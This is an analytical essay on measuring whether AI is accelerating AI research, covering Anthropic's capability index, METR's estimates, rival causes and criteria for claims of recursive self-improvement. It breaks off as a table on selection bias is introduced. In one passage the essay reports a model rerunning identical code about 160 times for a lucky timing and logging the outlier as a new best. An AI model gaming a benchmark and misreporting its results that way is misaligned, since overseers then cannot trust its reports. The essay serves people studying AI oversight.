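The range is almost the same as Anthropic's, even though the company's rate was constant until the last release. A later breakpoint gives a higher ratio because the slope after it is fitted to fewer ordinary models alongside the exceptional one. With the latest possible breakpoint, the gap between two models determines that whole slope. Researchers should therefore expect a single jump to produce a wide range of ratios that rise as the breakpoint moves later.

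Anthropic published the whole range instead of choosing one breakpoint, which was sensible because searching for the best break often produces a false alarm. All three ratios were above 1, so the trend bent upward whichever breakpoint was used. The size of the bend varied with the breakpoint, and two of the possible readings fall on opposite sides of the twofold threshold the company cared about. Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

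### Refitting the index

Anthropic also estimated the uncertainty in the scores used to draw the lines. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as a 95% interval for each model's score. Mythos Preview had a wide interval because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, leaving few that could measure it precisely.

Those intervals are probably still too narrow. Any two of the samples share at least three quarters of their benchmarks, so the refits resemble each other more than results from new benchmarks would. For a simple average of independent results, the spread across 80% samples is only half the usual standard error, and Anthropic does not mention widening its intervals to correct for this. The refits also vary only the benchmarks, not the models, so they don't measure how much the slope might have changed if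 one discovery had come six months later.

Anthropic also refit the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time. It did so because a company keeps adding benchmarks, often ones on which its newest model does well. If every new Claude model had looked like a break in the trend at release, a break at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic explains the purpose of this check but gives no figures for it. In a separate check, it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found that the direction of the bend was fairly stable but its size was sensitive to these changes. Anthropic's greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks.

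### A jump or a faster rate

The April result could have meant that Anthropic had made a one-off jump and would then carry on at the old rate from a higher level, or that it had begun to improve faster with every model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the Mythos Preview result, estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks which of these explanations is right.

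Suppose the company in the invented series goes back to gaining three points per model after the jump. With the breakpoint fixed at the fifth model, the slope ratio falls from 4.0 to 2.5 after one more release, 1.9 after two and 1.4 after four. If the faster rate were real and lasting, the ratio would stay at 4.0. Later models can therefore separate a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration, but slowly, because a year after a one-off jump the estimated rate would still be 40% above the old one.

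The first evidence favoured a jump. A reader commenting on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, continued the earlier linear trend. But Opus 4.7 belongs to a family of smaller models and scored below Mythos Preview, so the frontier rule excludes it. It is a point on the old trend only if the series consists of Opus models rather than Anthropic's best models. The commenter also suggested that a company that starts training a much larger model should expect a one-time gain from its size.

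Anthropic's later estimates suggest a lasting change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and Infobae reports a figure of 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. In an August risk report, published between the April card and these two, the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

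The estimates 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are weak evidence that the rate is itself rising, because they share most of their data and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty in each.

### METR's estimate

METR made the most thorough attempt to settle the question. Over eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, a small team studied the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models and data on its training compute, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If so, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old rate.

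The interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. The high end is slightly above the interval, but the low end is well below it and close to no acceleration. If the October 2025 break was chosen because the curve bends there, the interval is also too narrow, as it is for any break chosen from the data.

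In a separate overall judgement, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team had expected to find less acceleration. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explains that a clear acceleration was surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing computation.

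The summary also lists reasons why the estimate may be wrong. The true acceleration could be greater because:

- some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months;
- automating more research tasks could speed up progress again;
- AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

It could be smaller because:

- factors other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research progress;
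- AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check;
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

An unusually slow baseline period can make a large difference, since a slope ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's graph, puts the later trend at about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 and the baseline period was unusually slow, the ratio would be 1.45 with the same models since October 2025.

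One of METR's alternative analyses, which included models from all developers, gives a similar estimate of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 comes from a baseline error. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, that would affect the comparison with other companies more than the change in Anthropic's own rate, unless Anthropic's attention to benchmarks had also changed.

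Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It let METR show the AECI graph but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR's staff saw more and reached about the same figure, which should give that figure some support, but they also report that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

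### What the unreleased models add

METR's data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, whose training ended in July; Model 3, which followed in August and September; and Model 4, in September and October. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included these models.

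An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the margin of error. The unreleased models matter more for determining the shape of the curve. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably describe Anthropic's history as a jump at Mythos Preview with the same rate before and after, but the later unreleased models score too high to fit that description.

They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of rate. When dprkay allowed for both, the line after Mythos Preview was 1.63 times as steep as the line before. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised this to 1.69. Both versions fit the graph quite well. They suggest that part of METR's 1.9 may come from fitting one straight line across a step, as in the invented series, but that a substantial acceleration remains after allowing for the step.

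The extra models are also not all independent observations. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which corresponds to three weeks of progress at the current rate. dprkay thinks they are probably versions of the same underlying models. Counting both versions as separate models would make the trend look better established than it is.

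Adding unreleased models can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 15 points a year, and the company releases each one three months after finishing it. An analyst dates the old models by their release and the newest, unreleased one by the end of its training. Over the final year the analyst sees 15 months of progress, or 18.75 points, and calculates a slope ratio of 1.25. Using one kind of date throughout removes the error. Including unreleased models from the earlier period also helps, and METR's data contained one from 2022.

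The smaller models also seem to be catching up. dprkay's recent trend excluding Mythos models is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. At those rates the smaller models would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one of the rates has to change. If Anthropic is using Mythos to train its smaller models, their fast progress may be a one-off gain that ends when they catch up. In that case, a test based on Opus models alone would overstate the lasting rate, just as one that stopped at Opus 4.7 would have understated it.

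All of these analyses test whether the rate changed once, but acceleration across generations would require it to keep rising. Dprkay hypothesizes that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently approached twice the old rate. That would be a rising rate, but three or four noisy models in each stage are too few to establish it. The next year of data should be more informative. Over the year from October 2026, AECI would rise about 15 points at the old rate, 29 at the new one, and more than 29 if Anthropic is still accelerating.

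### Google DeepMind and the public measures

Google DeepMind reached a different result for its own models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

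These statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was explaining where the gains came from, and AI can contribute a great deal to progress even when its rate stays the same, particularly if improvements are getting harder to find. He was also speaking some weeks later, and newer models may have changed the trend by then. Google DeepMind's steady index is still the best available reason not to treat Anthropic's acceleration as typical of the industry.

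The public Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers every company, suggests that companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, traces the index's 2024 break, when its best score began to rise about twice as fast, to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. This shows in Epoch's public scores as well as in AECI, so it can't be purely a product of Anthropic's private benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, but the industry's best score did not double its pace twice, because Anthropic started behind the frontier and then took the lead. Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

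A company that is behind can double its speed without changing the industry's trend, but once it leads, its rate becomes the frontier's rate. If Anthropic continues to improve at nearly twice its old pace and releases its best models, the public index will have to steepen too. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the frontier had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and above the earlier trend. One model isn't enough to establish a new slope, as Mythos Preview demonstrated in April.

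The two indexes also weight abilities differently. Todd could not get a clear explanation of why they diverge. His best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's top scores. He pays most attention to AECI because coding agents seem more likely to start a feedback loop. That is a good reason to study it, but the emphasis on coding makes AECI less suitable for claims about AI in general.

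METR's time horizons are the closest thing to a public check on coding ability. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, which is the same as METR's figure for the period after 2024. This estimate is consistent with a break in 2024 followed by a constant rate. However, a single doubling time can't rule out a smaller change in the rate within the period it describes, and the estimate covers only public models.

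The doubling time seems fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, including tasks where people failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would underestimate the length of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time would be wrong.

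The public index and the time horizons show similar trends, partly because they measure similar things. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's 3.6 months for the 50% horizon. This conversion doesn't work for AECI, since Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

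Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary work inside the companies. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. If that ratio were constant, it would not affect the estimated rate of improvement. Naam argues that it is growing, which would mean that benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

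METR's August 2026 note on discovery measures model capability less directly, because it counts published results. A model may improve for months before anybody uses it to solve a problem, and discoveries can speed up because more people start using an existing model. Its counts could show whether faster improvement is having an effect, but they can't confirm METR's 1.9.

| Measure | What it covers | Recent pattern |
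|---|---|---|
| AECI, as METR analysed it | Anthropic's best models, including unreleased ones | About 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Google's models | Steady rate up to October 2026 |
| Epoch's public index | The best public model from any company | About twice as fast since 2024, with one result above trend in November 2026 |
| METR's time horizons | Public models on mostly software tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months, close to the rate since 2024 |
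| METR's discovery series | Published results, whether by people or AI | Solved Erdős problems seem to speed up in 2024 and 2026 |

Each row measures something slightly different. The first three could all be correct if Anthropic caught up with the frontier and then passed it while Google kept a steady pace.

On the day METR's report came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his and that Anthropic would publish its own report on its speed of progress in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's pretraining loss curve, which he presented as a response to OpenAI's publication of a similar one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss measures how well a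 model compresses text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

Loss doesn't depend on which benchmarks a company chooses, so it avoids the greatest uncertainty in AECI. But it misses any acceleration from reinforcement learning. Loss falls over time at both companies, which shows improvement. To show acceleration in pretraining, it would have to fall faster after late 2025 than before, on a scale justified in advance.

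## Finding out whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. A growing AI company also hires researchers, buys chips, gathers data and finds better training methods, and any of these could have caused it.

AI caused part of the rise only if the pace would have been lower without it. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points last year and 20 this year. If they would have gained 14 this year without AI, because the company had hired more researchers, AI accounts for 6 of the 10 extra points. If they would have gained only 8, because the easy ideas were running out, AI accounts for 12 points, which is more than the whole rise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so any figure for AI's share depends on a guess about how much the models would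 have gained.

The cause matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July as two conditions. Progress must be running, or about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the reason is AI rather than computation or other inputs.

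In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic first checks whether progress has sped up at all, reasoning that if it hasn't, AI can't have sped it up. That follows only if progress wouldn't have slowed without AI. If a company's yearly gain would have dropped from 10 points to 5 and AI kept it at 10, AI has doubled the pace even though progress hasn't sped up.

### The other explanations

| Rival cause | Evidence that would count against it |
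|---|---|
| More training compute | Training compute grew no faster after the bend than before it |
| More experiments | Progress also sped up on projects whose computing budget for experiments stayed flat |
| More staff | Headcount grew at its old rate, or the gains came from teams that hadn't grown |
| A new training method | Models trained without the method also improved at the faster rate |
| Human discoveries | Dated notes and code show that AI proposed the ideas, or that people couldn't have tested them in time without it |
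| Better data | The old training recipe gains little when engineers run it on the new data |

Almost all of this evidence is inside the company. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR saw a good deal of it, including training compute by domain, past gains in algorithmic and data efficiency, headcount, and records of which staff had produced which advances. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one row of the table, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but it had always done so, and the old trend already includes the effect of that steady growth.

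AI can also contribute to the acceleration through the other causes. If a model wrote the code that cleaned a new dataset, better data and AI both explain the gain. A new training method is a rival explanation only if people would have found it just as soon without AI. Checking off the rows therefore shows what changed in the company, but someone still has to find out why.

The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is a new training method, the one behind reasoning models. OpenAI's rate of progress had already doubled in 2024, when those models arrived, and nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration could have come from adopting the same method a year later. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration in its measures to reasoning models.

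The two explanations predict different trends. A one-time change in method should produce a single bend and then a steady new slope, as it seems to have done at OpenAI. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the slope should keep rising unless new ideas get harder to find just as quickly. Anthropic could already get some evidence by checking whether the bend came after it scaled up reasoning training.

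### Anthropic's four arguments in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's scores bent Anthropic's curve upward, but the company gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct reason for not attributing the acceleration to AI was that people had made the advances. It interviewed the researchers involved, who said the AI models available at the time had given no significant help. The company admits that this is the reason it can least support in public, because the details of the research are secret, although it told outside reviewers more. The interviews are decent evidence about who had the ideas but weaker evidence about speed, because a researcher may remember an idea as entirely their own and forget that an AI assistant wrote the code for the twenty failed experiments that led to it. The argument also covers only the gains that Anthropic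 could identify.

Anthropic is right about the timing, but this establishes less than the company wanted. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects how fast people and earlier models built it, and its own contribution could appear only in its successors. That is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it is not evidence that the model will contribute little. If weaker models had already helped to bend the curve, a stronger one would presumably bend it further.

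Anthropic also looked into several claims, made by staff in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than claimed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. But Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only the impressive claims. Those were more likely to be overstated than understated, and the follow-up may have missed unreported contributions that were more important than they seemed. Reliable execution of other people's ideas can also speed up research a lot, particularly where there are more ideas than people to test them.

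Staff experience supports the narrower conclusion that the model couldn't replace a researcher. Of 18 people Anthropic surveyed, one thought it was already as good as an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level with three more months of work on its scaffold. The system card describes one session in which the model, asked to make a program faster, ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in search of a lucky timing. The model recorded one of these outliers in its notes as a new best. Counting experiments would have made the session look much more productive than it was.

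The remaining argument was about arithmetic. The fourfold gain in productivity that staff reported with Mythos Preview does not, Anthropic argued, produce fourfold progress.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research needs computation as well as labour. If every researcher has four times as many ideas ready to test but the company has no more chips, the ideas queue. Researchers also tend to test their best ideas first, so the extra ones are worth less on average. A common way to express this is to let the pace of progress vary as research labour raised to a power below one:

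pace = labour^a

With an illustrative exponent of 0.4, a fourfold gain in labour productivity multiplies the pace by 4^0.4, or about 1.74. Doubling the pace requires multiplying productivity by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7.

Anthropic's system card doesn't publish an exponent, but it estimates that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, so about 40-fold. If the relationship is a power law, that implies an exponent of about 0.19. A model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli also uses, has an exponent of 0.55 for labour. The exponent makes a large difference:

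| Exponent | Pace after a 4-fold productivity gain | Pace after a 12-fold gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | About 40-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 5.7-fold |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.9 times | 3.5-fold |

A fourfold productivity gain more than doubles progress only if the exponent is above 0.5. Anthropic is right that productivity overstates progress, but whether it does so by enough to keep the company below its threshold depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

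Survey respondents estimated productivity relative to having no AI, but the slope ratio compares one period with an earlier one in which staff already had some AI. If earlier models had made staff 1.5 times as productive, their productivity rose from 1.5 to 4 times the no-AI level between the periods, a factor of 2.7. With an exponent of 0.4, that multiplies the pace by 1.48 instead of 1.74.

### Why people overestimate how much AI helps them

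The survey answers may be too high. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. A job that took ten hours now takes 6.4, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive. The researcher may well think of the coding when asked about AI's effect, and report a number much closer to ten.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For this reason, METR (2026) separated speed from value in its survey of technical workers. An engineer who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but the gain is small if the chart wasn't worth five hours, or even one. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median of 1.4 to 2 times as much valuable work among 349 workers, and warns that even this may be too high. Speed can also understate the gain if AI lets people take on tasks that are more valuable but take just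 as long.

A bad company survey can hide an acceleration as easily as exaggerate one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR judged that the results were weak evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

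By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The doubling could still be informative if the same people had answered the same question each time, since a constant exaggeration would cancel out, but with informal polls there's no way to know whether they did.

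Researchers can also count code instead of asking people for their opinions. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The Decoder quotes the company calling this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and adds that Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose view some colleagues dispute, argues that the count is still informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, if output rises as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output.

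The inference from the code count depends mostly on the assumption about quality, because agents can easily write ten lines where a person would write four. Even if each researcher's output really doubled, the pace of progress would be only 1.32 times as fast with an exponent of 0.4. So the code count is, at best, evidence that AI made a real contribution, but it doesn't show that progress doubled.

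### METR's estimate of 80%

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times its old pace and the 80% refers to the extra 0.9, AI contributes 0.72 and other factors contribute 0.18. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.2 times the old one. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and the overall pace is uncertain too. If the pace were 1.3 times the old one, AI's 80% share would be only 0.24.

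Part of the reasoning was to eliminate other causes. METR ruled out training compute. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's faster rate has lasted since 2024, and the usual explanation is a new training method. The argument therefore works better against a burst of hiring or a single dataset than against a method that keeps producing gains as the company scales it.

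METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though hard to interpret. Staff said AI was helping people rather than making the most important advances by itself, and ETV Bharat reports that they described "signs of life" of more autonomous work.

Outsiders can't check how METR got from this evidence to 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. METR had sent the company a report of about 100 pages, and says that its sources were fairly narrow and that Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. The secret could be a training method, which would favour the rival explanation, or a better way of using AI agents. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to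 disclose when they depended on redacted evidence, so the 80% is best treated as the judgement of informed people who can't publish most of their reasoning.

#### Computation for experiments

Even if training compute didn't cause the acceleration, the compute that researchers use to test ideas could have. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, roughly in proportion. Once he counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below 50%. His calculation uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress varies as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, though he says the result doesn't depend on this exact formula.

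Here is what the model gives when AI doubles effective research labour and the company doubles its budget for experiments:

| | Old experiment budget | Doubled experiment budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| **With AI** | 1.46 | 2.00 |

AI alone adds 0.46 to the pace and computation alone adds 0.37. The remaining 0.17 appears only when the company has both, and arithmetic can't determine how to divide it between them. AI's share of the doubling is therefore between 46% and 63%.

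The answer also depends on why the company bought the chips. If it would never have bought them without AI, removing AI would remove the whole acceleration, so AI caused all of it. But if the question is whether the acceleration would continue with outside inputs held constant, the extra computation is one of those inputs and shouldn't count towards AI's share. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure could both be right if METR credits AI with the computation that was bought because of it. Tadepalli's version of the question is closer to the right one for testing whether recursive self-improvement sustains itself.

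#### Two judgements about different periods

METR's conclusion and Anthropic's in April cover different periods, so they need not conflict. Anthropic was explaining a bend that led up to a model its staff first used in February 2026. METR was describing October, when staff had worked with Mythos-class models for months. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's argument about timing implies the same pattern, since Mythos Preview could only contribute to the models that came after it.

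The two accounts are compatible only if the early cause faded. Suppose human discoveries raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one last winter. On METR's figures, everything other than AI now adds only about 0.18, so most of that earlier 0.6 must have worn off while AI's contribution grew to replace it. This is possible, since the effects of one-off discoveries do wear off, but AI would have had to replace them without much of a dip in between. Nostalgebraist's explanation, a single method that is still working, is simpler. The public can't check whether this replacement appears in Anthropic's records of who and what produced each advance.

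### What AI adds when it works alone

Some researchers have tested AI's contribution directly by giving AI agents research problems that people had already solved but not published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to work on each paper's central question, and the original authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. Still, a grader's taste is unlikely to explain a failure to make any substantial progress.

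A task with quicker feedback went better. An outside partner tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement them, but warned that this problem was unusually easy to check.

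The agents' failures on the two NeurIPS papers are evidence that AI could not do open-ended research by itself in mid-2026. They have much less bearing on METR's 80%, because METR thinks the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people. An agent that does all the engineering but chooses the wrong question could still be an excellent assistant to someone who has chosen the right one. To measure how much AI helps, a test has to compare researchers with and without it.

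### Randomising access to AI

The Decoder reports that METR has said such a comparison would be extremely informative but hard to organise. A company could run one by randomly choosing half its projects to get the newest model while the rest keep last year's, which is more realistic than giving up AI altogether. Every project would have the same budget for experiments. Staff who don't know which model each project used would then score how much each project had improved the company's training methods. Because the assignment is random, hiring, data and company-wide discoveries would affect both groups equally, so they wouldn't explain a difference in scores.

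Smaller effects take more projects to detect. Suppose a project one standard deviation above average makes 1.65 times as much progress as a typical one. The company would then need about 20 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of progress, and about 115 for the same chance of detecting a 1.3-fold increase. A large company might manage 20, but it has few projects of the highest importance and would be reluctant to handicap any of them.

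People may also refuse to take part. METR had this problem in a trial that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. As the tools improved, some developers declined to join, and others didn't submit tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Because these developers and tasks were missing, METR (2026) considers its later estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect. An employer can require participation, but it can't easily stop control-group members from asking colleagues with the new model for help.

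Staggering access to a new model is less demanding. When the model is ready for internal use, the company gives it to a few teams at a time, in random order, until every team has it after a couple of months. Suppose teams with the model go from 10 useful results a month to 15, while teams still waiting go from 10 to 12. Then something other than the model has raised every team's output by 20%, and the model has added a further 25%. But a couple of months is short for research, and waiting teams can still use code and ideas from teams that already have the model, which makes its effect look smaller than it is.

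Either design could also vary the budget for experiments, giving four groups (old or new model, with the old or doubled budget). The company would then fill in the table from Greenblatt's model with measurements instead of assumed exponents, and settle much of the disagreement between Tadepalli and METR. However, each group would be smaller.

A positive result would show only that the new model speeds up individual projects. If faster projects compete for the same chips or the same final training run, speeding up all of them will help the company less than speeding up a few. A trial that gives the model to 10% of teams could therefore find a large effect that mostly disappears when every team has it. Comparing divisions in which a tenth, half and nearly all of the teams have the model would reveal this, but few companies have enough separate divisions to make the comparison.

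The only evidence of what caused the bend in Anthropic's curve in late 2025 is in records, because nobody can run a trial on a period that has passed. These records show when each idea first appeared in someone's notes, how many experiments it took, who or what wrote the code, and how long similar work had taken a year earlier.

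## Criteria for claiming, rejecting or suspending judgement

Few results will settle whether self-improvement is accelerating, so it matters what people conclude from the rest. A claim of acceleration can fail in three different ways:

- **Unsupported:** the evidence would look much the same whether the claim was true or false.
- **Constant or falling:** a sound test has ruled out any acceleration large enough to matter.
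- **Undetermined:** the test was sound, but its results fit both a meaningful acceleration and a constant rate.

An unsupported claim may still be true. METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence.

To reach a verdict on a claim of acceleration, a reader can take these steps:

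1. Establish what the team is claiming, on what scale, and whether the rate is per generation, per month or per unit of resources.
2. Look for faults that could have produced the result. If the team can't correct for one, the claim is unsupported.
3. Compare the 95% confidence interval for the trend with zero and with the smallest effect of interest, which the team should have registered. An interval entirely above zero shows a rising rate. An interval entirely above the smallest effect shows a meaningful acceleration.
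4. If the 90% interval lies entirely below the smallest effect, reject a meaningful acceleration. If none of these conditions holds, the result is undetermined.

The second step depends on which way a fault biases the result. A budget that grows from round to round tends to raise the later gains, so it undermines a finding of acceleration. It makes a finding of no acceleration more convincing, because the lineage failed to speed up even with a growing budget.

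### Minimum evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The system got better | The final version beats the original on held-out tasks in repeated runs, with the same base model and the same budget per task | A higher score on the tasks that guided selection |
| The system got better at improving systems | A later improver beats an earlier one in repeated same-start comparisons on equal budgets, working on systems unfamiliar to both | A better final agent, or a rising curve |
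| The rate of improvement is rising | The trend in held-out gains is above zero across several independent lineages, on a scale and denominator chosen in advance | One lineage that curves upward, or more frequent releases |
| The rate would go on rising with outside inputs held constant | The rate rises on a fixed budget without growing human help, and rises faster than with a frozen improver; later improvers also win same-start comparisons | A rising rate at a company whose staff and computation are growing |

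Some published results don't meet even the criteria in the first row. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of self-improving agents, describes HarnessX, a system that raised agents' scores by an average of 14.5% across five benchmarks. All the scores come from the tasks that guided its changes, so it's unclear how much better the agents would do on other tasks.

An AI company has only one lineage of models, so it can't meet the standard for a rising rate in this way. It has to rely on predictions registered before its next few models.

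Weco AI, which makes AIDE², grades self-improving systems on a similar scale. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a system is "Net Positive" if it makes repeated improvements that carry over to new tasks, on a fixed budget and against a fair human-built baseline. It reaches "Ignition" when the improved agent is also a better improver. iCompaas quotes Weco's definition of a further level, "Inflection", at which progress accelerates with a fixed amount of effort. Inflection combines the last two rows of the table. Keeping those rows separate is useful because a company may have good evidence that its rate of progress is rising but none about what would happen if it stopped buying chips.

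### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose an improver writes ten new versions of an agent, all equally good. Their measured scores will differ by chance, and the team will keep the version with the highest score. The highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, so if the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen version looks about 3 points better than it is. With 100 versions, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high.

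Chance errors can be large on small benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search used 50 Polyglot tasks, so each task was worth 2 percentage points, as Li and colleagues point out. At the winning agent's success rate of 38%, the chance error is about 7 points. The measured gain fell from 24 points on those tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark, and chance error may explain part of that drop.

Selection bias distorts a test of acceleration only if it changes between generations:

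measured gain = true gain + (bias in this generation − bias in the previous one)

In the next table, two teams each have an agent that truly gains 5 points every round, and each team reports the selection score of the best of ten equally good candidates. One team tests every candidate on 600 tasks. The other reduces the number of tasks each round because its agents are becoming more expensive to run.

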